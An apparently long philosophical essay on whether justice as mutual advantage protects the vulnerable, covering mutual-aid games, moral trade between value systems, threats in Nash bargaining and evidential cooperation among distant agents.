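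Suppose the group has 20 members, two of whom can never give. One random member falls sick in each round, and every other member who is able to give can pay 1 to provide help worth 3. Members give if the sick person is in good standing. Anyone who fails to give when she should loses her good standing until she next makes a required contribution, while the two who cannot give always keep theirs. With $n$ members, $v$ of them unable to give, a cost of $c$, a benefit of $b$ and a chance $p$ of another round, giving pays if

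$$c\le\frac{p\,b\,(n-v-1)}{n-p}.$$

The right-hand side is the value of the help that a defaulter can expect to miss before she regains her standing. If the chance of another round is 90 per cent, it comes to 2.4, which is well above the cost of 1. The group could also adopt other rules, and these are the average payoffs per round:

| Rule | Each member who can give | Each member who cannot |
|---|---|---|
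| Help nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Help everyone | 1.60 | 2.70 |
| Help only those who can give | 1.70 | 0 |

All three rules are equilibria, since nobody gains by being the only one to break the rule. If nobody helps, a lone donor loses 1 and gets nothing back. If members help only those who can give, someone who also helps the two who can't gives up more and gets nothing extra in return. If members help everyone, a member who neglects those two risks getting no help when she falls sick.

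Helping everyone lowers each of the 18 contributors' payoffs by 0.10 a round compared with the narrower rule, and it gives each of the other two 2.70. Many people would think this well worth it, but contributors who care only about their own payoffs would prefer the narrower rule.

The folk theorems of game theory show that when patient players interact repeatedly, suitable punishments can sustain almost any arrangement that gives each player more than she could secure by herself. A person who can neither contribute nor retaliate can secure nothing by herself, so contributors could sustain a rule that gives her half of the good, a tiny share, or nothing. Eriksson objects that Vanderschraaf doesn't explain why self-interested people would set up punishments for neglecting her in particular. Vanderschraaf acknowledges that he has shown only that self-interested people can agree to share equally,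 not that they will.

### What could select the kinder rule

Uncertainty about who will contribute would help protect some people who contribute nothing now. If contributors could not tell which inactive people would stay inactive, they could not exclude those people without also excluding some they want to insure. Young children and people with temporary illnesses benefit from this, and people who become disabled later in life may too, because every contributor faces that risk. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, adds the case of sleepers, who can contribute nothing until they wake. Mutual advantage easily explains why hardly any society lets people's claims lapse while they sleep.

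People with severe disabilities from birth are usually easy to identify, so uncertainty gives them little protection. Still, identifying them takes some effort. In the example, contributors would prefer to help everyone if sorting people reduced each contributor's payoff by more than 0.10 a round. Eriksson suggests that something similar may have happened in human evolution. On this account, sharing was beneficial overall and keeping track of the exceptions wasn't worth the effort, so people came to feel that they should share with the vulnerable generally. This plausibly explains where the feeling came from, but it gives no reason to share to a contributor who lacks the feeling and can sort people with little effort.

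Some philosophers argue that people whom others regard as vulnerable do contribute, or could. Disability depends partly on surroundings, and someone who cannot walk may be much less disabled in a town with ramps. The bargain can therefore probably include many of these people. But if contributors cooperate only for mutual advantage, they would build the ramps only if they expected to get back more than they spent.

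Others have proposed that severely disabled people contribute trust or affection. Eriksson replies that people without disabilities can be trusting too, and that nobody's survival should depend on making a provider feel loved. A parent's love may protect a disabled child, but the parent will probably die first. Counting obedience to the law as a contribution would not help much either. Contributors have no reason to reward someone for refraining from harm she could not do, and a person who cannot work also needs food, which an agreement not to harm each other would not provide.

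Vanderschraaf proposes a formal condition, Baseline Consistency, to narrow down the equilibria. It permits only agreements that people would not have to renegotiate if the surplus grew or shrank. He shows that equal sharing can meet this condition, but Eriksson points out that other equilibria meet it too, and it is unclear how unequal they are.

Sugden's explanation is more psychological. When a practice of mutual aid requires every healthy member to give, people can easily come to read the rule as binding only the healthy members who are able to give. They may also feel that it would be inhumane to withhold such important help from people who cannot contribute through no fault of their own. Once the group adopts this wider rule, each member has a selfish reason to follow it. Members also come to resent those who break it, and bystanders sympathise with that resentment, so following the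 rule feels like a duty.

This seems the most likely way for a real community to reach the kinder equilibrium. People would then choose the rule out of fellow feeling, and self-interest would only give them a reason to keep it. If Bostrom's sand-counter lived in such a community and needed its neighbours' help, it would have reason to help the vulnerable without caring about them. This improves on Hume's account, which gave his powerless creatures no protection from people without sympathy. But a group of 18 sand-counters would have no reason to adopt the wider rule. If they inherited it, none of them would gain by breaking it alone, but they would all gain by agreeing to repeal it.

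### Whether the protection amounts to justice

Sugden denies that the wider rule is mutually advantageous even when everyone follows it. He imagines mutual aid starting with agreements between two people, such as Hume's farmers, and then spreading. A self-interested person would never make such an agreement with someone who could not return the help. He therefore thinks the duty to aid the vulnerable is one of humanity rather than justice, but he sees no reason why the label should matter if people follow the rule and feel bound by it.

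Whether help is called a duty of humanity may indeed matter very little to the person who needs it, but it matters a good deal to anyone hoping to derive concern for the vulnerable from strategic reasoning without relying on sympathy. A duty of humanity depends on sympathy.

Eriksson makes a related criticism of Vanderschraaf's method. Vanderschraaf is one of the critics who think Gauthier's starting point hides a moral principle, which he takes to be a set of property rights. Eriksson argues that Vanderschraaf does much the same when he requires contributions only from people who are able to make them. Self-interested contributors would have no reason to choose that requirement, so a theorist who chooses it for them is relying on a prior view of what justice demands.

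Vanderschraaf could reply that his theory doesn't require selfish people. Eriksson treats the theory's agents as purely self-interested, but Van Schoelandt notes that Vanderschraaf's definition of justice as mutual advantage also allows for altruism and concern for a community. If the 18 contributors each valued the welfare of the other two at more than 0.10 a round, helping everyone would be to their advantage. The two would then depend on what the others happened to care about, as they did under Gauthier's theory.

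Van Schoelandt separates three claims that critics might be making. The first is that mutual advantage cannot possibly protect the vulnerable, which Vanderschraaf refutes with a single working model. The second is that the protection is merely contingent. Van Schoelandt admits that mutual advantage theorists cannot guarantee it, and thinks they must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice. The third is that protection is improbable, which is partly an empirical question about what affects how likely communities are to include the vulnerable. Judging by the game alone, a community of selfish people who can easily identify lifelong dependants will probably exclude them.

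The philosopher Jeppe von Platz grants that Vanderschraaf's game shows that concern for the vulnerable can arise in some situations. But as he understands the objection, justice must guarantee equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations, and an example of a fortunate community does not answer that objection.

No moral theory can guarantee good treatment, as a defender might point out, since people can ignore Scanlon's principles as easily as Vanderschraaf's. The critics' objection is about which treatment counts as unjust. For Scanlon, a community that lets a disabled woman starve has wronged her, whatever its customs are. But if justice is whatever convention a community has settled on for mutual advantage, a community whose convention leaves her out has done her no injustice. Eriksson asks whether Vanderschraaf would accept every such convention as just, and observes that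 rejecting some of them would mean judging them by an independent standard.

Even if the vulnerable were reliably protected, members might owe this good treatment only to one another, a worry Van Schoelandt mentions but sets aside. In the game, other members punish a provider who gives nothing to a permanently inactive partner. A provider could therefore always share without giving any weight to the partner's interests.

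### Animals

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf argues that without the contribution requirement, a society might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and certain nonhuman creatures. He concludes that the real danger for the theory is that it includes too much.

This is correct as a claim about what the game permits. A community could treat cows as permanently innocent and punish anyone who mistreated them. Laws against animal cruelty have roughly this structure, since people enforce them against other people. But a community could equally punish anyone who failed to leave half of each harvest in front of a statue. In both cases the threat of punishment would make people comply, and the cow's ability to suffer would not help explain why they did.

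The insurance argument does distinguish between recipients, in a way that disadvantages animals. People have reason to protect infants and the sick because they have been infants and may fall sick. This reasoning doesn't extend to cows, because people don't risk becoming cows and can easily tell them from contributors. The spacefaring visitors could reason in the same way about the planet's inhabitants if they were sure they would never become so weak themselves. Vanderschraaf does not assume that the members of a society must be human, but he expects most communities to draw the boundary between humans and other species because it is so conspicuous.

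The number of dependants also matters. Suppose the 18 contributors in Sugden's game extend the rule to animals that are as likely as they are to need help, and that helping an animal is as much of a burden as helping a person. With a 90 per cent chance of another round, the rule remains an equilibrium with up to 28 dependants, but no more. Beyond that, contributors have to give help so much more often than they need it that losing their good standing no longer deters them from refusing. Merely leaving an animal alone may be much less of a burden than helping a person, which would raise the limit, but giving up meat or farmland might be a greater one.

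## Trade between value systems and protection through a party that cares

A community may have no use for cows, but someone who cares about cows can pay it to leave them alone. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) imagines a deal of this kind between two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer in the meat industry. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, but he is a contractualist who thinks animals don't matter morally, and he finds eating meat slightly more convenient. Without changing each other's minds, they agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. In return for a small sacrifice, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year more for his cause. Victoria roughly doubles the animal suffering she prevents, at a modest cost.

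Ord calls this moral trade, an exchange made possible by differences between the parties' moral views. Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, and the two donations would cancel out. If both think well of Oxfam, each would rather see the $2,000 go there. The deal can still work if they have some disagreement about the facts. If each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively, each sees the two donations as a net $500 for their own cause. They should still switch if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as at their own charity.

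Only one party to the trade needs a moral aim. Victoria could pay a stranger who only wants the money. Bostrom's sand-counter could also take part if someone offered to help it count.

### Land for studios

The gains are largest when each party owns what the other could use better. Suppose Clara cares only about art and Felix cares only about animal welfare. Clara owns 100 hectares of farmland. The rent from each hectare would buy her one painting a year, but Felix could use the hectare to give four rescued animals a good life. Felix owns 100 rooms in a city. The rent from each room would let him look after one animal, but Clara could use the room as a studio where a painter makes three paintings a year.

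| | Clara's paintings | Animals with good lives |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses their own property | 100 | 100 |
| They swap | 300 | 400 |

Both do far better by their own values. Another 300 animals have good lives, although the animals offered Clara nothing and could not have harmed her.

Clara gives up the land to get the rooms, and Felix wants it because he cares about animals. In general, this kind of trade protects beings without leverage when a party with leverage values them, and as far as that party has something to offer in exchange. That party could care about weak reasoners, animals or minds that nobody has created yet, so trade can protect more kinds of beings than Gauthier's theory can. But the argument gives only Clara a reason to act. It assumes Felix's concern for animals, and she would have had the same reason to swap if he had wanted the land for statues.

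Trade can also serve less kind aims. If Felix wanted cheap meat, the same swap might fill the land with crowded sheds. Ord acknowledges that moral trade is guaranteed to improve things only in the traders' own view, and that it could make things worse in the view of others. He thinks such harms are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part. Cows can't take part, so this is reassuring only if enough people trade on their behalf.

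### What a weak sponsor can buy

Suppose Felix has only 10 rooms, so that without a trade he could look after 10 animals. Clara would give up at most 30 hectares for the rooms, since 30 hectares bring her as many paintings as 10 studios. Nash's solution gives Felix about 16 hectares, enough for 65 animals. With one room he could help six or seven animals, and with none he could help none, though the animals would need the land just as much in each case.

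A weak sponsor can do better when others lose very little from the first steps towards protection. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, racing against animal welfarists, who want to reduce that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Whichever side controls the first artificial general intelligence can impose its values everywhere. If victory is worth 100 to either side, defeat is worth 0, and their chances are equal, each can expect 50. They could instead agree to remove about 60 per cent of the suffering animals, choosing those that the ecologists value least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Tomasik suggests that this might be worth about 60 to each side.

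To calculate other cases, he assumes that if the welfarists get $w$, the ecologists get

$$100-\frac{w^2}{100}.$$

Giving the welfarists their first 10 points therefore takes only 1 point from the ecologists, while giving them their last 10 would take 19. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, Nash's solution gives the welfarists about 34 points and the ecologists about 88. Even if the ecologists' chance is 99 per cent, the welfarists still get about 6, six times what they could expect from fighting. If the welfarists have no chance of winning, they get nothing. Tomasik concedes that such compromises reflect how much power each side has, even though we might prefer everyone to have an equal say.

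Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought apply similar reasoning to digital minds (minds that run on computers) in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Even if most people care little about such minds, a minority who do could trade for better treatment, provided it takes few resources. Tomasik suggests a possible trade. Some computer programs might contain parts that suffer, and people who want to minimise suffering could give up their chance of controlling some stars and planets. In return, others would use programs that don't suffer but need slightly more resources.

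### Agents that would rather fight

Compromise doesn't suit every agent. Tomasik describes an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. If it controlled all the available matter, $M$, it could build a brain worth $M^2$, so a fight with an even chance of winning everything is worth $M^2/2$ in expectation. Half the matter for certain is worth only $M^2/4$, so the agent would rather fight. He thinks such agents are rare.

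The economist Robin Hanson claimed that every side can expect more from compromise than from all-out conflict. A 2009 reply on Econlib raised the possibility that some parties have a comparative advantage in conflict. Strength alone isn't a reason to fight, because a strong party can demand a larger share of any settlement. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that two well-informed states should always prefer a settlement that roughly reflects their chances of winning. But that argument depends on war causing losses, so it wouldn't apply to visitors who could take the planet without any.

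Other people refuse on principle to compromise. The philosopher Juha Räikkä quotes several writers who doubt that compromise can settle conflicts of principle, including Søren Holm, who thinks it isn't viable when people's values conflict deeply. The example of Rebecca and Christopher shows that such people can still gain from a deal without settling their disagreement, but many may refuse anyway. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up something sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession from the other side on something else they hold sacred. A sponsor who thinks that killing animals is murder might refuse to negotiate over how many die, and more animals might die as a result.

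### Mistaken and absent sponsors

Felix could also be wrong about what is good for the animals. Their fate depends on what the stronger sponsor believes, whether or not it is true. The deep ecologists probably think of themselves as friends of wild animals, but they would use their bargaining power to preserve habitats in which many of those animals die painfully. If the welfarists are right about how bad such lives are, the animals would be better off if the ecologists had less power. Otherwise, the welfarists' own plan would destroy a great many lives worth living.

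Human beneficiaries can correct a mistaken sponsor. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that much past progress against discrimination and cruelty came from groups who protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens cannot do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might be even harder to represent, because their makers could design them never to complain, and even to enjoy servitude that is bad for them. A sponsor who relied on what such minds said would see no reason to bargain for their protection.

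Some beings may have no sponsor. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about this when power is concentrated, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right moral views. They are willing to rely on a minority as small as one person in a million, but the minority must have some resources to trade. If no visitor cares about the planet's inhabitants, and no one who could trade with the visitors does either, moral trade gives the visitors no reason to spare the inhabitants.

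### Checking that the animals benefit

Even a rich and well-informed sponsor has to make sure that the other side keeps its promises. An ordinary buyer soon notices if the goods don't arrive, but Felix is buying something for animals that cannot tell him whether they received it. Ord suggests that parties could check on each other, or deposit money that they would lose by breaking the deal.

Ord thinks another kind of trust is harder to establish. Victoria has to believe that Paul would have kept eating meat without the deal, and Paul himself may not know. Someone could exploit this uncertainty by starting to eat meat in the hope of being paid by a vegetarian to stop. Ord doubts that such behaviour would make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers if they thought the offers made things worse.

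That answer works better for offers than for threats. Victoria can decide not to offer strangers money for giving up meat, but she cannot stop a stranger from demanding money by threatening to hurt animals.

### Threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the danger with Alice and Bob. Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

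Nash's original solution took the disagreement point as fixed. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he extended it to situations where the parties can make threats. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes the steps of the game. Each player first chooses a threat. Once both know the threats, each demands a payoff. If some joint plan would give both players what they demand, they follow it, and otherwise they carry out their threats. The threats therefore determine the disagreement point, and each player chooses a threat for its effect on the final bargain.

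Suppose Clara and Felix can earn 100 units of money by working together or 40 each by working apart. She would spend hers on art and he would spend his on animals. Without threats, they split the extra 20 equally and get 50 each. Now suppose Clara can commit to mistreating a herd of animals if the talks fail. Doing so would cost her 5 units, and Felix would consider it as bad as losing 35. The disagreement point becomes 35 for Clara and 5 for Felix. They split the remaining 60 equally, so Clara gets 65 and Felix gets 35.

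Felix now has less than the 40 he would have earned if they had never met. In general, if a threat would cost Clara $a$ and Felix $b$, it raises her share of the bargain by

$$\frac{b-a}{2}.$$

When people bargain from Nash's threat point, a threat benefits the person making it if carrying it out would hurt the target more than it hurts them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows that this kind of bargaining can leave some players worse off than if everyone had just pursued their own goals.

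Felix gives in, so Clara doesn't mistreat any animals in this example. The animals are still worse off, because Felix has 15 fewer units to spend on them. Clara has no wish to hurt them, and if nobody cared about the herd, mistreating it would use up 5 of her units and gain her nothing. She has a reason to threaten the animals only because Felix values them. A sponsor can therefore expose the powerless to a danger they would not otherwise have faced.

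If Felix could commit to a threat of his own, to destroy paintings with the same loss to himself and the same effect on Clara, both disagreement payoffs would fall to zero and they would again get 50 each. But a person who objects to cruelty may also object to extortion. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people with the correct moral view may be less likely to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who make them.

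In Nash's game, the players always reach an agreement, so they never carry out their threats. Real bargainers can misjudge each other, and some may carry out a threat to show that they meant it. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate how much damage this could do if people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats and the rest on good things. If a unit of resources can do as much harm as good, the future loses only two percentage points of its value. If the harm counts a hundred times as much, it outweighs the good by 100 to 99, and the future is worse than nothing.

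### Resisting threats

Felix could adopt a policy of never giving in. If Clara knew about the policy and believed it, she would have no reason to make the threat, since she would only lose 5 units by carrying it out. But Nash's game assumes that the players can commit themselves irrevocably, as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) explains. If Clara commits herself before she learns of Felix's policy, or thinks he is bluffing, and he still refuses to give in, she will mistreat the herd. The more he cares about the animals, the harder it will be to convince her that he would let this happen.

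Tobias Baumann proposed in 2018 that an agent could deflect threats with a surrogate goal. Besides caring about preventing cruelty, Felix might make himself care just as much about preventing something harmless, such as the making of a particular kind of metal ball. If making the balls were slightly cheaper than mistreating animals, Clara would threaten to make them instead. Felix might still have to pay, but no animal would suffer if the talks failed. The difficulty is convincing Clara that he really cares about metal balls.

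Bargaining could instead start from the outcome the parties would reach if each pursued its own goals and did nothing merely to improve its bargaining position. For Clara and Felix this is 40 units each, so they would again end up with 50 each. This baseline also helps distinguish a threat from a refusal to trade. If Clara keeps her land because she wants the rent, she leaves Felix where he would have been anyway, but if she pays to mistreat animals she has no other reason to hurt, she is trying to extort something from him.

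The threat-free baseline resembles Gauthier's proviso, and it too is hard to justify to the party that would lose by accepting it. Clara gets 65 with threats and 50 without them. She might give up threats if she feared that others would threaten her, or if known extortionists had trouble finding partners, but both reasons depend on her circumstances. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* raises a further problem when there are more than two parties. Sometimes every arrangement that no group would gain by leaving gives somebody less than the baseline. Strategic reasoning alone therefore doesn't clearly favour starting from that baseline.

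A law could forbid threats, and most legal systems already punish some kinds of blackmail. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these laws don't rule out every threat to destroy something another person values, and suspect that the line may be hard to draw objectively. They also doubt that all parties would agree to a system that reliably prevented such threats.

Removing threats from the baseline would still leave a great deal of harm in it. People eat 200 million chickens a day because they like chicken, not to extort anything from vegetarians, and they would eat it even if nobody objected. A sponsor who bargains from that baseline has to offer something in return for every improvement in the chickens' lives.

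## Cooperation with distant agents through correlated decisions

Clara and Felix could swap land for studios because each could make an offer and see whether the other kept to it. Agents too far apart ever to exchange signals can do neither. Some decision theorists think such agents can still have reason to further one another's goals, because an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will choose. Their argument starts from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in *Scientific American* in 1983.

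### The donation game

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) describes a version of the game in which 20 people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without consulting one another. Answering C adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other 19 players, while answering D adds $5 to the player's own. Everyone cares only about their own money, and the letter explains that Hofstadter picked the players because they think alike about odd problems like this one.

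If everyone cooperates, each player gets $38, and if everyone defects, each gets $5. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the others do, a player gains $5 by defecting instead of cooperating, so under standard game theory, each player should defect.

Hofstadter thought that the players should cooperate. He compared their choice to an arithmetic problem, such as 507 divided by 13, where everyone who reasons correctly gets the same answer. If good reasoning leads one player to cooperate, it will lead the others to cooperate too, so each should choose the option that is best when everyone chooses it. He called this superrationality, where "super" means inclusive, as in "superorganism".

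Oesterheld prefers to rely on the players' similarity, because people in real life don't receive letters certifying that everyone is rational. The players need not be exact copies, since it would hardly matter if one were better at basketball or had received the letter in a different font. Suppose a player thinks each of the others will match her choice with probability $r$. She expects $38r$ dollars if she cooperates and $5+38(1-r)$ if she defects, so cooperating is better when $r$ is above about 57 per cent. At 60 per cent, she expects $22.80 from cooperating and $20.20 from defecting.

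Players can't expect to do better still by making exceptions for themselves. Suppose a player called Dennis adopts the rule that everyone should cooperate except people called Dennis. Nobody else has his reason for exempting Dennis, so he should expect a player called Dana to reason the same way and exempt Dana, and then everyone defects.

Learning too much about the other players can also remove the reason to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who can predict the replies almost perfectly and tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her choice now gives her hardly any further evidence about theirs, so she may as well take the $5. People on Earth usually know a good deal about how their neighbours will behave, so Oesterheld thinks superrationality has little bearing on how they should treat each other. It matters more between strangers who can learn nothing about each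 other's decisions.

### Strangers in a large universe

Astronomers can observe only part of the universe, and several well-supported cosmological theories imply that the rest is vast or even infinite. If so, it probably contains many intelligent beings whom nobody on Earth can ever affect or hear from, and some of them may think about cooperation much as people here do. No measurement could prove that the universe is infinite, but Oesterheld's argument requires only a very large number of agents.

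Such cooperation also needs agents that care about what happens far away. A person who wants less suffering, wherever it occurs, gets more of what she wants when a distant stranger relieves some of it, even though she will never know. Bostrom's sand-counter gains nothing from a distant stranger's actions because it cares about a single beach, but an agent that wanted someone to count the sand on every beach in the universe could gain a lot.

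Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with very little of it left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her and others who share her goal, or build a happy society that makes art and explores science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. An agent in another world values art and interesting things, which her world already has in abundance. Her world also contains wars, loneliness, blood sports and wild animal suffering, all of which she could reduce while giving up little of what she values.

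Neither can affect what the other does. But if they think alike, each can take her own generosity as evidence that the other will be generous too, and both gain far more than they give up. This is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Oesterheld called it multiverse-wide superrationality, using "multiverse" for any universe big enough to hold many agents. The victims of the wars and blood sports have nothing to offer in return, like the animals on Felix's land, but they also benefit because a distant agent cares about them.

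### How large the benefit must be

Suppose two agents can each pay a cost $c$ to give the other a benefit $b$. Let $P(C\mid C)$ be the probability that the other agent cooperates if the first one does, and $P(C\mid D)$ the probability that it cooperates if the first one defects. By cooperating, the first agent can expect $P(C\mid C)\,b-c$, and by defecting, $P(C\mid D)\,b$. Cooperating is better when

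$$b>\frac{c}{P(C\mid C)-P(C\mid D)}.$$

If the agents make the same choice 80 per cent of the time, whichever choice it is, the denominator is $0.8-0.2=0.6$, and the benefit must be at least about 1.67 times the cost. If they match 60 per cent of the time, the benefit must be at least five times the cost. At 50 per cent, the other agent is equally likely to cooperate whether or not the first one does, so no benefit is large enough.

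Lukas Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, extends this calculation to agents in different situations. Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can send Alice any sum. Each thinks that keeping to a deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to keep to it. If the deal is for Bob to send $2.33, Alice expects to gain half of $2.33, minus her $1, or about 17 cents. Bob expects to gain half of $5, minus his $2.33, or also about 17 cents.

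Alice sending $1 and Bob sending $2.33 are different acts, so it is less obvious why the first should be evidence of the second. Finnveden answers that they make the same choice at a more abstract level. Each decides whether to follow a procedure of looking for a joint plan from which everyone can expect to gain, and then doing their part in it. The reasons for following this procedure don't depend on anyone's particular situation, so one agent's decision to follow it may be good evidence about another's. Finnveden admits that agents who have to guess at one another's beliefs might arrive at different plans.

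### Why large numbers don't settle the matter

The correlation between any two distant agents is probably weak. Oesterheld replies that a weak correlation can be enough because there are so many agents. If a person's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect 10 million more of them to do so. The argument can succeed even if 99.99 per cent of agents don't correlate with her at all.

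But the many agents whose choices correlate with hers include some who share her goals, and they also give something up when they cooperate. Finnveden illustrates this with a paperclip maximiser who can make either one paperclip or six staples, and a staple maximiser who can make either one staple or one paperclip. Suppose each thinks that following a deal makes the other only 10 percentage points more likely to follow it. Then no deal between just the two of them can work. Each staple the staple maximiser agrees to give up is worth only a tenth of a paperclip in expectation to the paperclip maximiser, who would need more than ten such staples to make up for giving up one paperclip. The staple maximiser won't give up that many, because it expects only 0.6 of a staple in return.

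Now suppose there are a million of each, and that an agent's following the deal makes others with its own goal 20 percentage points more likely to do so. Under the deal, each paperclip maximiser makes six staples instead of a paperclip, and each staple maximiser makes an average of 2.5 paperclips instead of 2.5 staples. A paperclip maximiser who follows the deal can expect 100,000 more staple maximisers to follow it, which yields 250,000 paperclips. She can also expect 200,000 more of her own kind to follow it, which loses 200,000 paperclips. She comes out 50,000 ahead. By the same reasoning, a staple maximiser expects to gain 600,000 staples and lose 500,000. (The one item each agent makes or gives up at home is too small to matter.)

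The deal works because the agents' correlation with the other side is half as strong as their correlation with their own. In general, let $\rho_A$ be the ratio of A's correlation with the other side to its correlation with its own, and let $e_A$ be the amount A can produce for the other side by giving up one unit of its own goal. With $\rho_B$ and $e_B$ defined in the same way for B, some mutually beneficial deal exists if

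$$\rho_A\,\rho_B\,e_A\,e_B>1,$$

as long as one side can adjust how much it gives. Here the product is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times6\times1=1.5$. If all the correlations were ten times weaker, the ratios would stay the same and the deal would still work. Doubling the number of agents on one side wouldn't prevent a deal either, because the terms could shift to compensate. Oesterheld is therefore right that weak correlations needn't be fatal, but large numbers can't help an agent whose choices correlate almost entirely with those of agents who share its goals.

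### A common standard

The suffering reducer and the art lover also need to decide how much weight to give each other's goals. Suppose each can produce either 10 units for her own goal or 15 for the other's, in units they have agreed to treat as equal. If each counts her own goal double, she values her own 10 units at 20, so she works for her own goal and each goal gets 10 units. If each counts the two goals equally, she works for the other's goal and each goal gets 15.

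Oesterheld concludes that cooperators should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. The mathematical form comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each member of a group ranks gambles by expected utility, and that a compromise ranking does so too. Suppose also that whenever every member likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. Then, apart from the choice of scale, the compromise must have the utility function

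$$u^*=\lambda_1u_1+\lambda_2u_2+\dots+\lambda_nu_n,$$

where $u_1$ to $u_n$ are the members' utility functions and none of the weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_n$ is negative.

The theorem allows all the weight to go to one member, so it doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to help others. That reason comes from the correlation between the agents' decisions. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them is a separate and difficult problem. Oesterheld had no general proof that everyone must use the same weighted sum, but Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* later supplied one for a broad class of cases. If two agents trade off the same goals at different rates, each can shift slightly toward the goal it is relatively better at advancing, and both goals gain.

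Distance makes the common standard easier to apply. If what one agent achieves adds to what the others achieve, and they can't interfere with one another, each can maximise the weighted sum in its own region. This doesn't work for every goal. For example, if an agent wants a certain theorem to be proved somewhere but doesn't care about further proofs, whether it is worth working on a proof depends on what everyone else is doing.

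Even perfect correlation may not solve problems of that kind. In a game that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, 20 people can each send a telegram, and if exactly five do so, those five win a billion dollars each. If everyone sends one, or no one does, nobody wins. If they all reason alike, their best strategy is for each to send one with a probability of a quarter, which gives only about a 20 per cent chance that anyone wins.

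A cooperator who maximises the common sum acts much as a cosmopolitan would. She gives up her own projects whenever the same resources would do more for a stranger's, as measured by a standard that doesn't favour her. Gauthier's constrained maximiser does nothing as demanding as this. Yet the cooperator's final goal hasn't changed, and if she stopped believing in the correlation, she would have no reason to keep cooperating.

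### Bargaining without a meeting

Nobody can negotiate across such distances, but each agent still has to guess what terms the others would accept. Treutlein therefore models ECL as a bargaining problem with incomplete information, which means that the parties don't know one another's values or options. Each player has a type, consisting of its values and its opportunities, and has beliefs about how common the other types are. If $n$ players follow a plan in which type $t$ takes action $a_t$, a player of type $t$ expects

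$$u_{t,t}(a_t)+(n-1)\sum_{t'}p(t'\mid t)\,u_{t',t}(a_{t'}).$$

Here $u_{t',t}(a_{t'})$ is how much a player of type $t'$ achieves for the goals of type $t$, and $p(t'\mid t)$ is the probability a player of type $t$ assigns to any other player being of type $t'$. When $n$ is very large, the first term hardly matters, because almost everything the player cares about happens elsewhere.

How much agents gain from cooperating depends heavily on how common they think other values are. Suppose there are two types of agent, each with its own goal, and an agent that spends resources on a goal produces value equal to the square root of the amount spent. If each type thinks that half of all agents belong to the other type, then under Nash's bargaining solution every agent splits its resources equally between the two goals, and each type expects 41 per cent more value than without cooperation. If each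 type thinks that only a quarter belong to the other, agents spend a tenth of their resources on the other goal and gain about 5 per cent. If each thinks that a tenth do, they spend about 1 per cent and gain 0.6 per cent. The gains fall quickly because there are fewer agents of the other type to help, and each of them helps less. They fall more slowly if the returns to resources diminish more steeply.

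Treutlein favours Nash's solution partly because it is simple and follows from plausible conditions, so theorists in other parts of the universe might have found it too. This is a guess about alien psychology, as Treutlein more or less acknowledges, but it is hard to see what else agents in this position could rely on.

The usual test of whether agents would stick to a plan is unsuitable here. In a Nash equilibrium, each player does the best it can while treating the others' behaviour as fixed, so every agent in this model would ignore strangers' goals. Treutlein instead adapts the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. This is a set of probabilities for every combination of the players' actions, from which each player can work out what to expect from the others if it acts in a given way. The probabilities form a dependency equilibrium if, by this reckoning, each action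 that a player might take is at least as good for it as any alternative. (For actions with a probability of zero, the definition takes the limit of cases in which the probability is very small.)

In one of Treutlein's examples, players of two equally common types choose between a cooperative action, which gives 2 units to every player, and a selfish one, which gives 3 units to each player of the actor's own type and nothing to the rest. With ten other players, each can expect 22 units if everyone cooperates and 18 if everyone is selfish. If one player's selfishness would be evidence that all the others were selfish too, universal cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. With only one other player, each can expect 4 units if both cooperate and 4.5 if both are selfish. Cooperation then fails, because each player loses more by cooperating than it can expect to gain from the other's cooperation.

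Treutlein proves that any plan at least as good for every type as the selfish Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, as is the selfish equilibrium itself. So evidential reasoners could settle on generous terms, stingy terms or no deal, much as Vanderschraaf's contributors could. The result shows that cooperation is consistent with evidential reasoning, but the model assumes the correlation that sustains it. If the players' choices are independent, only Nash equilibria remain. The model also assumes a finite number of agents, although a universe large enough for ECL may well be infinite.

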